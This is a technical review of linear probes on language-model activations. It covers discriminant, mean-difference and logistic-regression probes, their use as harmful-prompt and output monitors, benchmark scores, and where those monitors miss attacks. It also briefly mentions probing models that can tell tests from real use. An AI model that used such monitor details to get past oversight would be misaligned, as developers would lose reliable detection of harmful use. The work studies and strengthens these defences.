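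Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, got a very different result when they compared all three probes on the same kind of activations. They gave models contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that requires JSON and a user message that requires plain prose, and tried to predict from the last token of the prompt which one the model would follow. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.97 for the linear discriminant, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the mean difference. The mean difference barely improved on a classifier that saw only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompts phrased them, which reached 0.80. The three probes ranked in the same order on Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b.

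The three directions were also nearly unrelated. The cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant averaged 0.022 over layers, which corresponds to an angle of almost 89 degrees. The factor 2√κ/(1 + κ) is also a lower bound on this cosine, so in at least one layer, the covariance matrix that Balp-Straffon and colleagues inverted must have had a largest variance more than 8,000 times its smallest. Part of that ratio may be estimation error, since covariances estimated from limited data tend to be more elongated than the true ones, but the spread was evidently far from spherical.

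The covariance most likely mattered so much here and so little for truth because these prompts are more varied. Combining 41 conflicts, 50 tasks and 25 pairs of phrasings produces a lot of variation unrelated to the outcome, like formality in the example above, whereas the statements about cities all follow one template. If so, the covariance should matter more for real user traffic than it did for lists of simple facts.

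The steering results support only part of Marks and Tegmark's argument. The discriminant separated the classes best, but adding its direction raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt only from 13% to 16%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, each fitted to a single conflict, raised it to 53%. The tilt argument predicts the discriminant's poor steering, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try steering with the mean difference, so their results don't show whether it steers the model better.

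### What the Gaussian assumption is worth

If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, logistic regression and the linear discriminant converge on the same rule, but the discriminant needs fewer examples. Efron (1975) quantified the difference using each method's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible. This excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. Efron defined the efficiency of logistic regression as the discriminant's excess error divided by logistic regression's, in the limit of large n, and found that it was typically between one half and two thirds.

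Logistic regression's efficiency relative to the discriminant falls as the separation Δ between the classes grows. For equally common classes, *Comparison of the Efficiency of Classification Methods* (Lee, 2010) gives efficiencies of 0.90 at Δ = 2, 0.64 at Δ = 3 and 0.34 at Δ = 4, so logistic regression needs about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.9 times as many examples to match the discriminant. When the classes are better separated, fewer examples lie near the boundary, and the rest have little effect on the logistic regression fit. The discriminant uses all the examples to estimate the means and the covariance. The support vector machine depends even more on examples near the boundary, and its efficiency at Δ = 3 is only 0.54.

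These ratios compare errors that can be tiny. For equally common classes at Δ = 3, the formulas that Lee reproduces give an excess error of about 0.14 × d/n for the discriminant and 0.22 × d/n for logistic regression, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of examples. With 100 examples per coordinate, that is 0.14 against 0.22 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error rate of 6.7%, a difference few developers would care about. The discriminant's advantage becomes substantial only when there are few examples per coordinate, and Efron's large-sample calculation no longer applies there.

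This gain is modest, and the Gaussian model may be false. Logistic regression is safer in that case because it assumes only that the log-odds are linear. On Lakkapragada's gamma and Poisson data, as on the exponential data, the two methods had similar accuracy, but the discriminant's probabilities were less reliable. *The effect of errors in diagnosis and measurement* reports that wrong labels and noisy measurements hurt both methods but improve logistic regression's performance relative to the discriminant. Safety datasets probably contain many wrong labels, since people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

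### More coordinates than examples

The discriminant has a more basic problem when examples are scarce. A pooled covariance estimated from n examples has rank at most n − 2, because each example contributes one direction of variation and subtracting the two class means removes two. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,898 independent directions. The discriminant is then undefined, because its formula divides by these variances.

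A shortage of examples also causes problems for logistic regression. When there are at least as many coordinates as examples, some weighted sum will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights then grow without limit and no best fit exists.

Having slightly more examples than coordinates makes the covariance invertible, but not reliable. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculated the error rate for Gaussian classes with equal covariances when d and n are both large and d/n approaches a fixed ratio γ below 1. With the same number of training examples in each class, their result simplifies to

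error rate = Φ(−Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ)))

The formula includes penalties for errors in the estimated means and the estimated covariance. Each estimated mean is slightly off in every coordinate, and over d coordinates these errors add 4γ of noise to the squared Mahalanobis length of the estimated mean difference. The factor √(1 − γ) comes from inverting the estimated covariance, which gives too much weight to directions where the sample happens to vary less than the population. When γ is small, the formula gives the same excess error as the classical one, 0.14 × γ at Δ = 3.

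At Δ = 3, the error rate is 6.7% for γ = 0, 16.9% for γ = 0.5 and 34.4% for γ = 0.9. Most of the increase comes from estimating the covariance. At γ = 0.9, the error rate would be 10.2% if a developer knew the true covariance and estimated only the means, and 31.8% if they knew the true means and estimated only the covariance.

For activations of 4,096 numbers, γ = 0.5 corresponds to 8,192 labelled examples. Even with 40,960 examples, the error rate would still be 8.2%. The formula also assumes independent examples. Taking 500 tokens from each of 200 prompts gives 100,000 activations, but these contain much less information than activations from 100,000 separate prompts would.

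When one class has fewer training examples, its estimated mean is noisier, and this noise biases the threshold against that class. Suppose that Δ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and only a tenth of the training examples are unsafe. With the threshold halfway between the estimated means, Wang and Jiang's general formula implies that the probe misses 34% of unsafe items and flags 11% of safe ones. Their correction to the threshold brings both error rates to about 20%.

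The mean-difference probe avoids the √(1 − γ) penalty because it doesn't invert a covariance matrix. How it compares with the discriminant depends on the true covariance. The table gives error rates at Δ = 3 for a spherical covariance and for one in which half the coordinates have nine times the variance of the other half. The gap between the means is the same in every coordinate.

| Coordinates per example (γ) | Linear discriminant, either covariance | Mean difference, spherical covariance | Mean difference, unequal variances |
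|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.9% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 0.9 | 34.4% | 10.2% | 29.6% |
| 2 | no inverse | 13.8% | 34.4% |

The mean difference is better than the linear discriminant when the covariance is spherical and data are limited. When the variances are unequal, the discriminant is better until γ, the ratio of coordinates to examples, reaches about 0.8. For 4,096 coordinates, it therefore needs roughly 5,000 examples to outperform the mean difference. It would need fewer if the covariance were more elongated.

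### Shrinking the covariance

Developers do not have to choose between an unreliable covariance and none at all. Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance with a blend,

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αvI

where Σ̂ is the estimate, v is the average variance per coordinate and α is between 0 and 1. Any α above 0 makes the blend invertible, because no direction has zero variance any more. At α = 0 the probe is the ordinary discriminant. At α = 1 the covariance is spherical, and the probe is the mean difference.

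Even a rough choice of α can reduce errors substantially. For a spherical true covariance with Δ = 3 and γ = 0.9, Wang and Jiang's formulas imply that an equal blend of the estimated covariance and the identity scaled by the true variance cuts the error rate from 34.4% to 12.0%. At γ = 2, where the ordinary discriminant does not exist, the same blend has an error rate of 16.0%. But shrinkage makes the probe less accurate if the estimate was already good. In the example with variances 1 and 9, where the covariance is known exactly, an equal blend raises the error rate from 29.9% to about 33%.

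In 2004, Ledoit and Wolf proposed choosing α to minimize the expected squared error of the blended matrix, as *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (Shen and Dong, 2025) describes it. Let B be the expected squared error of Σ̂, summed over all entries, and let A be the squared distance between the true covariance and the spherical one. The expected squared error of the blend is (1 − α)²B + α²A, which is smallest at α = B/(A + B). So the method shrinks more when the estimate is noisy and less when the true covariance is far from spherical. Both A and B are unknown and have to be estimated from the data.

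For the covariance with unequal variances in the table, the best α by this criterion is about 0.44 at γ = 0.5, 0.76 at γ = 2 and 0.94 at γ = 10. A ratio of 10, or about 410 prompts for 4,096 coordinates, is not extreme for safety probes, and at that ratio the discriminant is mostly a mean difference.

Some versions of the blend, including the one that Shen and Dong give for regularized discriminant analysis, add αI without multiplying it by the average variance, so the effect of a given α depends on the scale of the activations. Given the gap in scale that Sadeghi and Becker found between models, α = 0.1 would far outweigh the covariance in their Llama model and have almost no effect on a direction with average variance in their Gemma model. The most accurate covariance estimate also may not give the most accurate classifier, because Ledoit and Wolf's criterion depends mostly on the directions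 with large variances, while Σ⁻¹ gives most weight to those with small ones.

Also in 2004, Bickel and Levina argued for a different simplification, keeping the variances but ignoring the correlations. According to Wang and Jiang, Bickel and Levina showed that the full discriminant approaches random guessing as d/n grows without limit. A rule that treats the coordinates as independent requires estimating only 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million covariance entries. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns this rule into a mean difference, so it is guaranteed to keep at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the separation, where κ now comes from the correlation matrix.

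The independence rule matches the full discriminant in the example with variances 1 and 9, because the coordinates are uncorrelated, but it doesn't help in the example with truth and formality, where the whole problem is a correlation. It also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation space leaves the scores of the mean difference and the full discriminant unchanged, but it changes which correlations the independence rule ignores. The coordinates of the residual stream are much more arbitrary than natural ones such as blood pressure and age in a medical classifier, so there is less reason to ignore correlations between them.

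Shen and Dong learn the inverse covariance directly, as a matrix of rank 20 or less plus a multiple of the identity. With 4,096 coordinates, this requires estimating about 82,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. Their method outperformed other classifiers, including logistic regression and a discriminant with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, in 17 of 20 simulated comparisons.

The mean difference is good enough for many projects, and it takes the least work. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, with a separate mean-difference probe for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. Each of these 480 probes needs only two averages and a subtraction. Llorente-Saguer's 200 prompts were too few to fit an ordinary discriminant, and the mean difference labelled "LDA" in that work is the discriminant with α set to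 1.

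## How well do discriminant probes detect harmful prompts and outputs?

Two 2026 studies fitted linear discriminants, with a covariance correction, to language models' activations on large sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The discriminants detected harmful prompts about as well as the best separate safety classifiers and usually a little better than logistic regression, although the benchmarks are easier than the scores suggest. The evidence on harmful outputs comes mainly from Anthropic, which uses linear probes in production but trains them by gradient descent, without computing a covariance matrix.

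### A discriminant at every layer

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a detector called the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator. They ran a model on labelled prompts and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. At each layer they computed the mean of the safe activations, the mean of the unsafe ones, and a single covariance matrix for both classes, which they regularized so that it had an inverse. The probability that a prompt is unsafe, judged from one layer, is then

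P(unsafe | x) = exp(−½D₁²) / (exp(−½D₀²) + exp(−½D₁²))

where D₁ and D₀ are the Mahalanobis distances from x to the unsafe and safe means. This is Bayes' rule for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, so each layer's classifier is a linear discriminant with the halfway threshold. Chrabąszcz and colleagues print exp(D) where the formula needs exp(−½D²), which would give the higher probability to the more distant class. The slip is presumably only in print, because the vectors that they describe storing, Σ⁻¹μ for each class, belong to the correct formula.

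Finally, the Moderator combines the layers by taking a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights learned under a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Each probability is an S-shaped function of a linear score, so the sum is not linear in the activations and the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it. This matters fairly little, because the best single layer scored within a point of the full Moderator on all four models tested. Chrabąszcz and colleagues picked that layer using the evaluation data, however, which slightly inflates its score.

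### What an F1 score of 88 means

Both studies report F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier table of ten prompts, precision and recall are both 75% at a threshold of 6, so F1 is 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of test items that are unsafe. If most are unsafe, a classifier can get a high F1 by flagging everything. The next table shows this for the eight benchmarks that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used. The "flag everything" column follows from the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. WildGuard is a separate 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, the strongest of the five they tested.

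| Benchmark | Safe / unsafe prompts | Flag everything | Moderator, Llama 8B | Moderator, OLMo2 7B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 126 / 233 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| HarmBench | 0 / 239 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 / 522 | 47.4 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 72.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 / 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 / 362 | 22.5 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 70.1 |
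| WildGuardMix | 945 / 754 | 61.5 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 210 / 2,000 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| XSTest | 249 / 197 | 61.3 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| Average | | 70.8 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 88.9 |

Two of the benchmarks contain no safe prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get around safety training, the Moderator on Llama scored slightly below a classifier that flags everything. An average of 88 is therefore best compared with the average of about 71 that such a classifier would get. ShieldGemma's average, 73.1, is only slightly above that baseline.

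ToxicChat probably gives the best idea of performance on real traffic, because it consists of questions that people sent to a chatbot, 13% of them harmful. The Moderator's F1 on this dataset with Llama is about 69%. If its precision and recall were both 69%, it would miss 112 of the 362 harmful prompts and flag 112 of the 2,491 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 4.5%. On seven collections of plainly harmless prompts, such as school mathematics and coding tasks, the same Moderator flagged under 1% on average. But it flagged 3.9% of the Alpaca instructions, which are closer to everyday requests.

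WildGuard is the fairest comparison because its training data come from the same collection as the Moderator's. The other classifiers learned different definitions of harm from different data, so part of the Moderator's lead over them may reflect a better match between its training labels and the test labels. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the OLMo2 version of the Moderator on other data, its average score fell from 90.2 to 82.4 with Aegis and 84.3 with ToxicChat.

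### What the covariance adds

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested which parts of the Moderator matter by replacing the Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance, and the combination of layers with the last layer alone. They also compared the last-layer discriminant with logistic regression. The table gives the average F1 on the same eight benchmarks.

| Classifier | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
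|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, ordinary distance | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Last layer, logistic regression | 84.5 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Last layer, Mahalanobis distance | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| All layers, ordinary distance | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Choosing the nearest mean by ordinary distance is equivalent to using a mean-difference probe with its threshold halfway between the means. On the last layer, adding the covariance correction to this probe improved F1 by 6 to 10 points. The gain is weaker evidence for the discriminant than its size suggests, because the correction changes the threshold as well as the direction. If the halfway point is a bad threshold for the mean-difference scores, F1 will be low even if the scores rank prompts well.

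A second study suggests that the threshold explains much of the gain. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, also fitted a discriminant at every layer, on the same training data and the same four model families, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. Their detector, HERALD, scales each last-token activation to length 1 and projects it onto that layer's direction, which gives one score per layer. It then reduces the scores to seven numbers, such as the final score, the total rise and the first layer at which the score is high. A neural network with about 290 parameters uses these numbers to make the final classification. Replacing the discriminants with mean differences lowered the average F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. The network learns its own threshold, so a badly placed halfway point does no harm. It can also make up for a weak direction at one layer by using the others.

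HERALD's main scores, 86.3 on Llama and 89.3 on OLMo2, are for the whole system rather than any discriminant alone. With only the last layer's projection, the scores were 84.7 and 87.8. Random directions gave 77.2 and 79.9, so they set a higher baseline for this design than flagging everything, which scores 70.8.

The last-layer discriminant beat logistic regression on all four models in HERALD's tests and on three of four in the Moderator's, by at most 2.6 points. Efron's result would predict a small advantage if activations were Gaussian with equal covariances, but the advantage is weak evidence that they are. Neither paper reports how strongly its logistic regression penalized large weights, and a badly chosen penalty could easily lower its score by two points. The two studies also share their benchmarks and model families, so the eight comparisons aren't independent.

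Shrinkage was essential. Without it, HERALD's average on Llama fell by 25 points to 61.3, and with 100 training examples the loss was 27 points. Having far fewer examples than coordinates, the reason Mohammad and Bayazıt give, can't fully explain this, because their full training set has more than 10,000 examples for activations of 4,096 numbers. At that ratio, the large-sample formula in the last section predicts a moderate loss, not a score worse than a random direction's. A more likely reason is that HERALD fits its directions and its small network on the same prompts. An overfitted direction separates those prompts much better than it separates new ones, so the network is trained on scores very different from those it later receives.

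Mohammad and Bayazıt describe their directions as stable because directions from different random splits of the training data had a cosine similarity above 0.97. But each split used 80% of the data, so any two splits shared about four fifths of their examples. Their comparison with separate safety classifiers is also hard to rely on. They report an average of 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured 79.6 on the same eight benchmarks. The classifier that Mohammad and Bayazıt identify as Aegis scored within two points of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' Llama Guard 3 on every benchmark, so the labels may be mixed up. Mohammad and Bayazıt also write that HERALD beats all four classifiers on WildJailbreak on every model, but their results show this only for OLMo2, with 98.4 against 96.9.

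The Moderator's learning curve fits the theory better. On Llama, it averaged 82.7 with 100 training prompts, 86.2 with 1,000 and 87.8 with 10,000. The 100-prompt score is close to the 83.7 that the version with ordinary distance reached on the full training set, which makes sense if regularization removes most of the covariance information when there are so few examples.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

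Llorente-Saguer measured how many attacks a probe would catch if it could flag only 1% of safe prompts, which F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't measure. The tests covered twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and in most cases the probe used the largest value of each activation coordinate over a prompt's tokens. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, 250 of which sound harmful.

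The mean difference reached an average AUROC of 0.975 and a recall of 70.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A second direction came from optimizing the ranking itself. AUROC changes in jumps as w turns, so Llorente-Saguer maximized a smooth stand-in, the average over all pairs of

1 / (1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

where xᵢ is an unsafe activation and xⱼ a safe one. The search started from the mean difference and moved an average of 9 degrees away from it. AUROC rose only to 0.982, but recall rose to 79.7%.

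The benefit varied greatly between models. Recall rose from 65% to 83% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model but stayed at 86% in the corresponding Llama model. In Llama, the mean difference may already have been close to the best direction, or the search may have stalled near its starting point. The recall figures are rough because the threshold is set by only seven or eight prompts, 1% of the 750 harmless ones. For one Qwen2.5 model, the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 46% to 84%.

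If the scores for harmful and harmless text followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.975 would give a recall of about 67% at this false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.982 would give about 74%. The measured averages are a few points higher. The same calculation overestimated ShieldGemma's recall by 15 points, so it can err in either direction.

On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93% and WildGuard 99.6%, both well above the probe. The gap narrows when the probe uses the activation at the last token of chat-formatted prompts, where the ranking-optimized direction averaged 91% recall across the four instruction-tuned models. That is close to Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, while the probed models have about one billion.

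Changing the activation a probe uses also changes what it detects. The last-token and maximum rules gave directions about 73 degrees apart. To test whether they carry the same signal, Llorente-Saguer removed each activation's component along the last-token direction and fitted new probes to what was left. The AUROC of last-token probes dropped by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of probes on the coordinate-wise maximum changed by at most 0.02. The two rules seem to pick up largely separate signals, so a detector that used both might catch prompts that one alone would miss.

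These probes might detect that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful. To test this, Llorente-Saguer included versions of the models with weights edited to remove refusals. The ranking-optimized direction, refitted for each version, had an AUROC within 0.007 of its value in the unedited model. This suggests that a developer could still detect harmful requests after an attacker had disabled refusal, though the developer may have to refit the probe whenever the model changes. A mean-difference direction from the original Gemma 3 model had a recall of 18% on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to that version.

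How much safety training helps a probe is less clear. The Moderator averaged 88.3 on the instruction-tuned Llama model but 78.3 on the version without that training. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the mean difference's AUROC varied by at most 0.029 between versions of the same model. The Moderator's score fell most on XSTest, where safe prompts resemble harmful ones, and its threshold was fixed in advance. A probe on the untuned model may rank prompts almost as well but give them less predictable scores.

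Llorente-Saguer did not fit a covariance-corrected discriminant, and neither of the studies that did reports its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A nine-degree change in a probe's direction can raise recall by nine points, but no one has measured how much the covariance correction would improve recall at that rate, where developers most need the improvement.

### Google's probes for long prompts

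All three studies classify prompts, and so do the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind. These probes read every token at one layer near the middle of the model. The team trained them by minimizing cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, rather than by estimating means and covariances.

The main difficulty was length. It is expensive to train on very long prompts, and probes trained on short ones did badly on long ones. Averaging the token scores dilutes a short harmful passage, as in the earlier example of 20 harmful tokens out of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues compared several alternatives:

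- A moving average keeps a running score, half of it from the current token and half from the previous running score. The probe reports the highest value that this reaches.
- An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight in the average. On long prompts it raised too many false alarms.
- A "MultiMax" probe has several learned directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up these maxima.
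- The probe that they eventually selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest window.

The last three pass each activation through a small neural network first, so they are not linear probes. The best of them had about the same weighted error as Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The weighted error combines missed attacks and false alarms, and false alarms on ordinary prompts count most.

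Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars. The probe classifies a prompt by itself when its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the remaining 8% of prompts. Kramár and colleagues report no significant improvement against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's probes for outputs

A probe on outputs has to classify the text after every token, before the answer is complete. But in the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, each label covers a whole exchange between user and model, so a harmless opening sentence is labelled "harmful" if the dangerous part comes later. If the same opening occurred in one harmful exchange and one harmless exchange, ordinary logistic regression would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% at every token of that opening, although nothing harmful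 has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. First, they averaged the probe's score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Second, they weighted the loss at each position t in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score. If a harmful exchange scores −4 at 100 harmless positions and 3 at 50 harmful ones, the harmless positions together get about 0.2% of the weight, so the probe can call them harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the positions where the probe came closest to a false alarm. Each step improved the probe on its own, and both together worked best.

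The probe is linear and reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. Using fewer layers made it worse. To test it, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with a small separate classifier and slightly higher than with one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

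Unlike an ordinary miss rate, this figure counts an attack as successful only if the answer was detailed enough to be harmful and the probe never raised an alarm. The true rate may be higher, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because an alarm raised after the harmful passage still counted as a successful defence. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Setting the threshold on general conversations doesn't show this difference.

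In Anthropic's production system, an alarm from the probe sends the exchange to a separate classifier instead of blocking it. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. During a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic and the combined system flagged 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as running a separate classifier on everything. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

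A probe that is too weak to block requests by itself can still be a good first filter in such a cascade, because a first filter can tolerate more false positives. If the probe's scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, and its AUROC is 0.975, its recall is about 67% at a false-positive rate of 1% but 88% at 5.5%.

### Could a discriminant monitor outputs?

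Neither company's published comparisons include a linear discriminant. The studies of prompts use one activation and one label per prompt, which avoids a problem with fitting a discriminant to outputs. If a developer pooled all the tokens from harmful exchanges into one class, most of the tokens in that class would be harmless.

In an idealized case, this does less damage than it seems. Suppose that harmless tokens have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ in every exchange, and that a fraction f of the tokens in harmful exchanges are truly harmful, with mean μ₀ + d and the same covariance. The "unsafe" class then has mean μ₀ + f·d and covariance Σ + f(1 − f)·ddᵀ. The discriminant's direction is

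(Σ + ½f(1 − f)·ddᵀ)⁻¹ (f·d)

and by the same algebra that links least squares to Fisher's method, this is a multiple of Σ⁻¹d. Mixing in harmless tokens leaves the direction unchanged.

The threshold, however, ends up too low. If a tenth of the unsafe class's tokens are harmful, that class's mean lies only a tenth of the way from the harmless mean to the truly harmful one, and the threshold, halfway between the two class means, lies a twentieth of the way. With a true separation of Δ = 3, the threshold is 0.15 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the probe would flag 44% of harmless tokens. A developer would have to set a new threshold on complete exchanges, with the same smoothing as the live system.

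Real exchanges would also violate the first assumption. Harmless tokens in a conversation about nerve agents differ from harmless tokens in a conversation about cooking, so the discriminant would learn the topic along with the harm and might flag chemistry students. The weighted loss counters this when the training data include harmless conversations about chemistry, because it gives the most weight to those closest to being flagged. The same conversations affect a discriminant only through a mean and a covariance, which fully describe a class only if its activations are Gaussian.

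## Are language-model activations Gaussian?

Individual coordinates of an activation are usually close to Gaussian, except for a few coordinates and tokens with enormous values. The linear discriminant makes the much stronger assumption that the whole vector is Gaussian within each class. Studies that call activations "Gaussian" or "non-Gaussian" often measure different things, so two results that seem contradictory may both be right.

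### Five meanings of "Gaussian activations"

| What is supposed to be Gaussian | What one would plot | Role in the theory of the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate over many tokens | Coordinate 788 of a million activations | None directly |
| All coordinates of one token | The 4,096 numbers in one activation | None |
| The whole vector over all text | Every weighted sum of the coordinates | None |
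| The whole vector within one class | Every weighted sum, for safe text only | The proof that no classifier makes fewer errors |
| The probe's score within one class | w·x, for safe text only | The threshold and the predicted error rates |

If the activation vector is Gaussian within a class, then so are each of its coordinates and the scores of any linear probe. But a vector can have Gaussian coordinates without being Gaussian itself. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and let y equal x or −x depending on a fair coin toss independent of x. Both coordinates are Gaussian, but x + y is exactly zero half the time, so the vector (x, y) is not Gaussian.

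If a probe works well, the whole activation vector should not be Gaussian across all text. Two equally common bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart add up to a curve with two humps, so a study that pools safe and unsafe text may reject normality because of the separation that the probe uses.

The spread of numbers within one activation depends on the choice of axes. A rotation can turn a vector with 64 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 4,095 into a vector with 1 in every coordinate. The discriminant gives the same scores before and after the rotation, so the spread within one activation has no bearing on it.

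### Measuring a departure from the bell curve

The most informative check is a quantile-quantile (QQ) plot, which shows each value against the value expected at its rank in a Gaussian sample. Gaussian data fall on a straight line. Heavy tails bend the line upwards at the right end and downwards at the left.

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform distribution, and 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and slowly falling tails. Papers often report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

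The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of values below each point and the share a Gaussian predicts. With n independent values and a Gaussian fixed in advance, the test rejects normality at the usual 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 values and 0.0014 for a million. Real data are never exactly Gaussian, so with enough values the test will reject normality, however small the departure.

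*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the outputs of a classifier of digit images, with 5,000 outputs for each digit. The test statistic is roughly the squared correlation of the points in a QQ plot. It was between 0.983 and 0.998, so the plots were almost straight, but the test rejected normality for all ten digits.

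A small gap can still matter, though. If a Gaussian predicts that 0.1% of safe scores exceed a threshold and the true share is 1%, the gap at that point is only 0.009, but the probe raises ten times as many false alarms as predicted.

### Single coordinates

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted the values that enter and leave parts of these blocks in Llama-3-8B, at three depths, on ordinary web text. Judged by eye, the values entering the blocks looked Gaussian and those inside them looked Laplacian. They wanted to save computation by setting small values to zero, so they only needed to know that most values lie near zero.

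In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) found similar bell shapes, with a few heavy-tailed outliers, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They also judged the shapes by eye. Neither study separated the text into classes.

Two other studies separate the classes, though by topic or sentiment rather than safety. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examines each coordinate of Llama-3.2-3B's activations separately for each class in five datasets. It counts a coordinate as practically normal if its Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is below 0.1. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026) measures the skewness and kurtosis of coordinates within each class for DistilBERT, a small model that turns a text into a single vector.

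| Dataset | Llama: average kurtosis | Llama: coordinates with a gap below 0.1 | DistilBERT: average size of excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 3.16 | 99.9% | |
| AG News | 3.41 | 99.95% | 0.24 |
| SST-2 | 3.59 | 99.9% | 0.57 |
| IMDB | 3.93 | 99.95% | |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.99 | 91.3% | 0.60 |

The activations appear to have slightly heavy tails, based on their kurtosis. The 0.1 criterion adds little evidence because it is too lenient. The gap from a Gaussian with the same variance is only 0.062 for a Laplace distribution and 0.057 for a uniform one, so both would count as practically normal. Haider and colleagues also report an average skewness near zero, but left-skewed and right-skewed coordinates cancel out in such an average. Turazza and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of skewness, which gave 0.17 to 0.32 for text. The image features they tested were much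 further from Gaussian.

Turazza and colleagues write that they approximated these skewness and kurtosis figures from class counts, sums and sums of products, but those statistics determine only means and covariances. They presumably used the original vectors, in which case the figures are fine.

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, appears to contradict this. Singh applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the residual stream of Llama-3-8B and reports that 27 of its 32 layers are non-Gaussian. (Six layers are listed as passing, so either the list or the count is off by one.) Singh does not say which values went into each test, how many there were, or what mean and variance the comparison Gaussian had.

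The test must have used a fairly small sample. Singh's calibration text has 32 passages of up to 512 tokens, and the analysis skips the first eight tokens of each. At 4,096 coordinates per token, there are up to 66 million values. A test on all of them would reject normality over a gap of 0.0002, yet layer 7 passed with a p-value of 0.32.

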